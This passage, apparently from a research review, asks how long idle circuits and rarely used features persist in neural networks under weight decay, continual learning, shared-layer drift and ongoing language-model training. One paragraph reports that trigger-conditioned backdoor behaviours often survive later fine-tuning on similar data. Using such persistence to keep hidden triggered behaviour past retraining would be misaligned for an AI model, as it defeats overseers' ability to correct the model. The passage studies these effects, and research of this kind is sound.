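Unlike a displaced circuit, an idle branch produces no useful output on the training data at any norm, so weight decay would not maintain it at any dataset size. It also has no active competing circuit, so its removal can be slow.

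Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains why regularization preserved in-context learning in the 2023 experiments. Copying works for any number of characters, while memorizing becomes less efficient as their number grows, which fits the slower decline with more characters. But grokking can occur without weight decay, so efficiency under weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) treats competition between circuits as one of several mechanisms that can operate together.

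### Features that a new task never activates

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, come closer to the question of idle circuits. They study continual learning, in which a network trains on one task after another. In their feature-reader model, each feature i has a vector φ_i, and its activity on an input is f_i. The layer adds up the vectors in proportion to their activities, and a readout vector w turns the sum into an output:

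output = w · (f_1φ_1 + f_2φ_2 + …)

Training on a new task with correct outputs y changes each feature vector, on average, by

−step size × [sum over j of (w · φ_j) × average(f_if_j) − average(yf_i)] × w

If feature i never occurs in the new task, f_i is always zero, so both averages are zero and so is the change. The feature keeps exactly the vector it had after training on the old task, however long training continues.

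Weight decay breaks this protection by shortening the vector. The damage depends on how much the vector overlaps with others. Masip and colleagues measure a feature's allocated capacity as

(φ_i · φ_i)² / sum over j of (φ_i · φ_j)²

Suppose an idle feature has the vector (1, 0), and the new task keeps another feature at (0.6, 0.8). The idle feature's capacity is 74%. If decay shrinks its vector to (0.22, 0), its capacity falls to 12%, because the other feature now dominates the signal in that direction. If the two vectors were at right angles, the idle feature would have a capacity of 100% at any length above zero, and a later layer could amplify it. The paper argues that decay makes idle features fade but does not test this.

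The experiments tested the rest of the theory by training on five tasks in sequence, with 80 features in 20 dimensions. When the tasks used separate sets of features, a one-layer network forgot almost nothing. Forgetting was worst when later tasks activated old features that were irrelevant to the new answers. It was somewhat milder when the old features predicted the opposite answers, and milder still when they kept their old role.

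Depth weakened the protection even when the tasks shared no features. In a one-layer network each feature has its own weights, but in a deeper network different features pass through the same later weights. Suppose an idle feature has a weight of 0.5 in the first layer and then passes through a shared weight of 2, for a total strength of 1. If the new task raises the shared weight to 3, the idle feature's strength rises to 1.5 even though its own weight hasn't changed, and the old readout receives a signal that is 50% too strong. In the deeper networks, idle features did become stronger, and the old readouts decoded them incorrectly.

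A branch's behavior can therefore change even when its own weights receive zero gradient. Ordinary training can weaken, strengthen or distort the branch by changing the parts of the network it shares with active circuits. This applies directly to language models, where almost everything passes through shared layers, though the experiments do not show how large the effect would be there.

The paper's larger example is a vision transformer that learned to classify ten kinds of object, one pair at a time. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training continued, and the vectors of their important features became shorter. When the researchers built a new readout aligned with the changed vectors, accuracy recovered for the first pair but only slightly for the others, so the shortening explained most of the lost accuracy. Gradients from the new tasks must have shortened the vectors, because training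 used no weight decay. The experiment therefore does not show that idle features fade under weight decay, and the old features were not idle anyway, since they remained active on the new images.

*SingularClip* (2026) describes how developers sometimes reset neurons that almost no inputs activate, to restore the network's ability to learn. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that a related task can also recruit nearly unused neurons. A branch could therefore lose its neurons to new behavior before decay removed them.

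*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether idle units are useful if kept intact. Its basic method permanently removes units that current tasks use too little, which can destroy a unit that only one task in twenty needs. A second version set these units aside unchanged and reactivated them when a task needed them. With this version, networks trained with Adam kept about 4 percentage points more of the rarely needed content. Tasks with such content triggered over 120 reactivations each, compared with at most 8 for common content. An idle unit can thus restore old behavior when its condition returns, but this method protected idle units from change, which ordinary training does not do.

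Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor4Good* that behaviors developers train to appear only with a trigger often survive later fine-tuning on similar data. Training on less similar data can weaken them.

### How long training data influence a language model

Measurements on language models show how quickly the effect of particular training data fades. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured the loss of fully trained models on each training batch, in the order the batches were used. This re-evaluation curve would be flat if a model retained every batch equally well.

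The researchers measured 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The final models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. The loss was lowest on batches from later in training, but often not the very last ones, because by then the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much. This dip in loss was smaller in models trained on more data per parameter, so these models retained less of any particular batch.

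The curve's shape depends mainly on AdamW's timescale, which the learning rate and weight decay determine. Bergsma and colleagues predict it with the formula

predicted loss = 1 − √c × t^m

on a scale where 1 means no special memory of the batch. Here t is the fraction of training completed when the model saw the batch, and c is the rescaled share of that batch's update in the final weights. The share c already includes the shrinkage from later weight decay. The factor t^m represents a further loss of influence, as later training changes the rest of the network and an old update no longer fits it. If m were 2, this factor would be 0.04 for a batch seen 20% of the way through training and 0.81 for one seen at 90%.

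The curves also predict when in training data have the most effect. The researchers trained ten 610-million-parameter models, placing the same code-rich data in a different tenth of each training run. The model that trained on these data where the curve was lowest did best on new code. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for the data was before that drop. The method also offers an explanation for why the largest Llama 3 model did not benefit from extra mathematics data at the end of training. That stage lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

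These results do not directly measure whether an idle branch survives. All the batches behind a curve came from the same distribution, so later batches kept reinforcing whatever they shared with the early ones. The curves track only the details particular to each batch, which rarely recurred. The weights that stored those details remained in use, so later gradients could overwrite them. Later gradients would not overwrite an idle branch with its own weights, so it could outlast ordinary details from the same stage of training. The curves also average over whole batches, so they could miss a few well-preserved details or a rare trigger.
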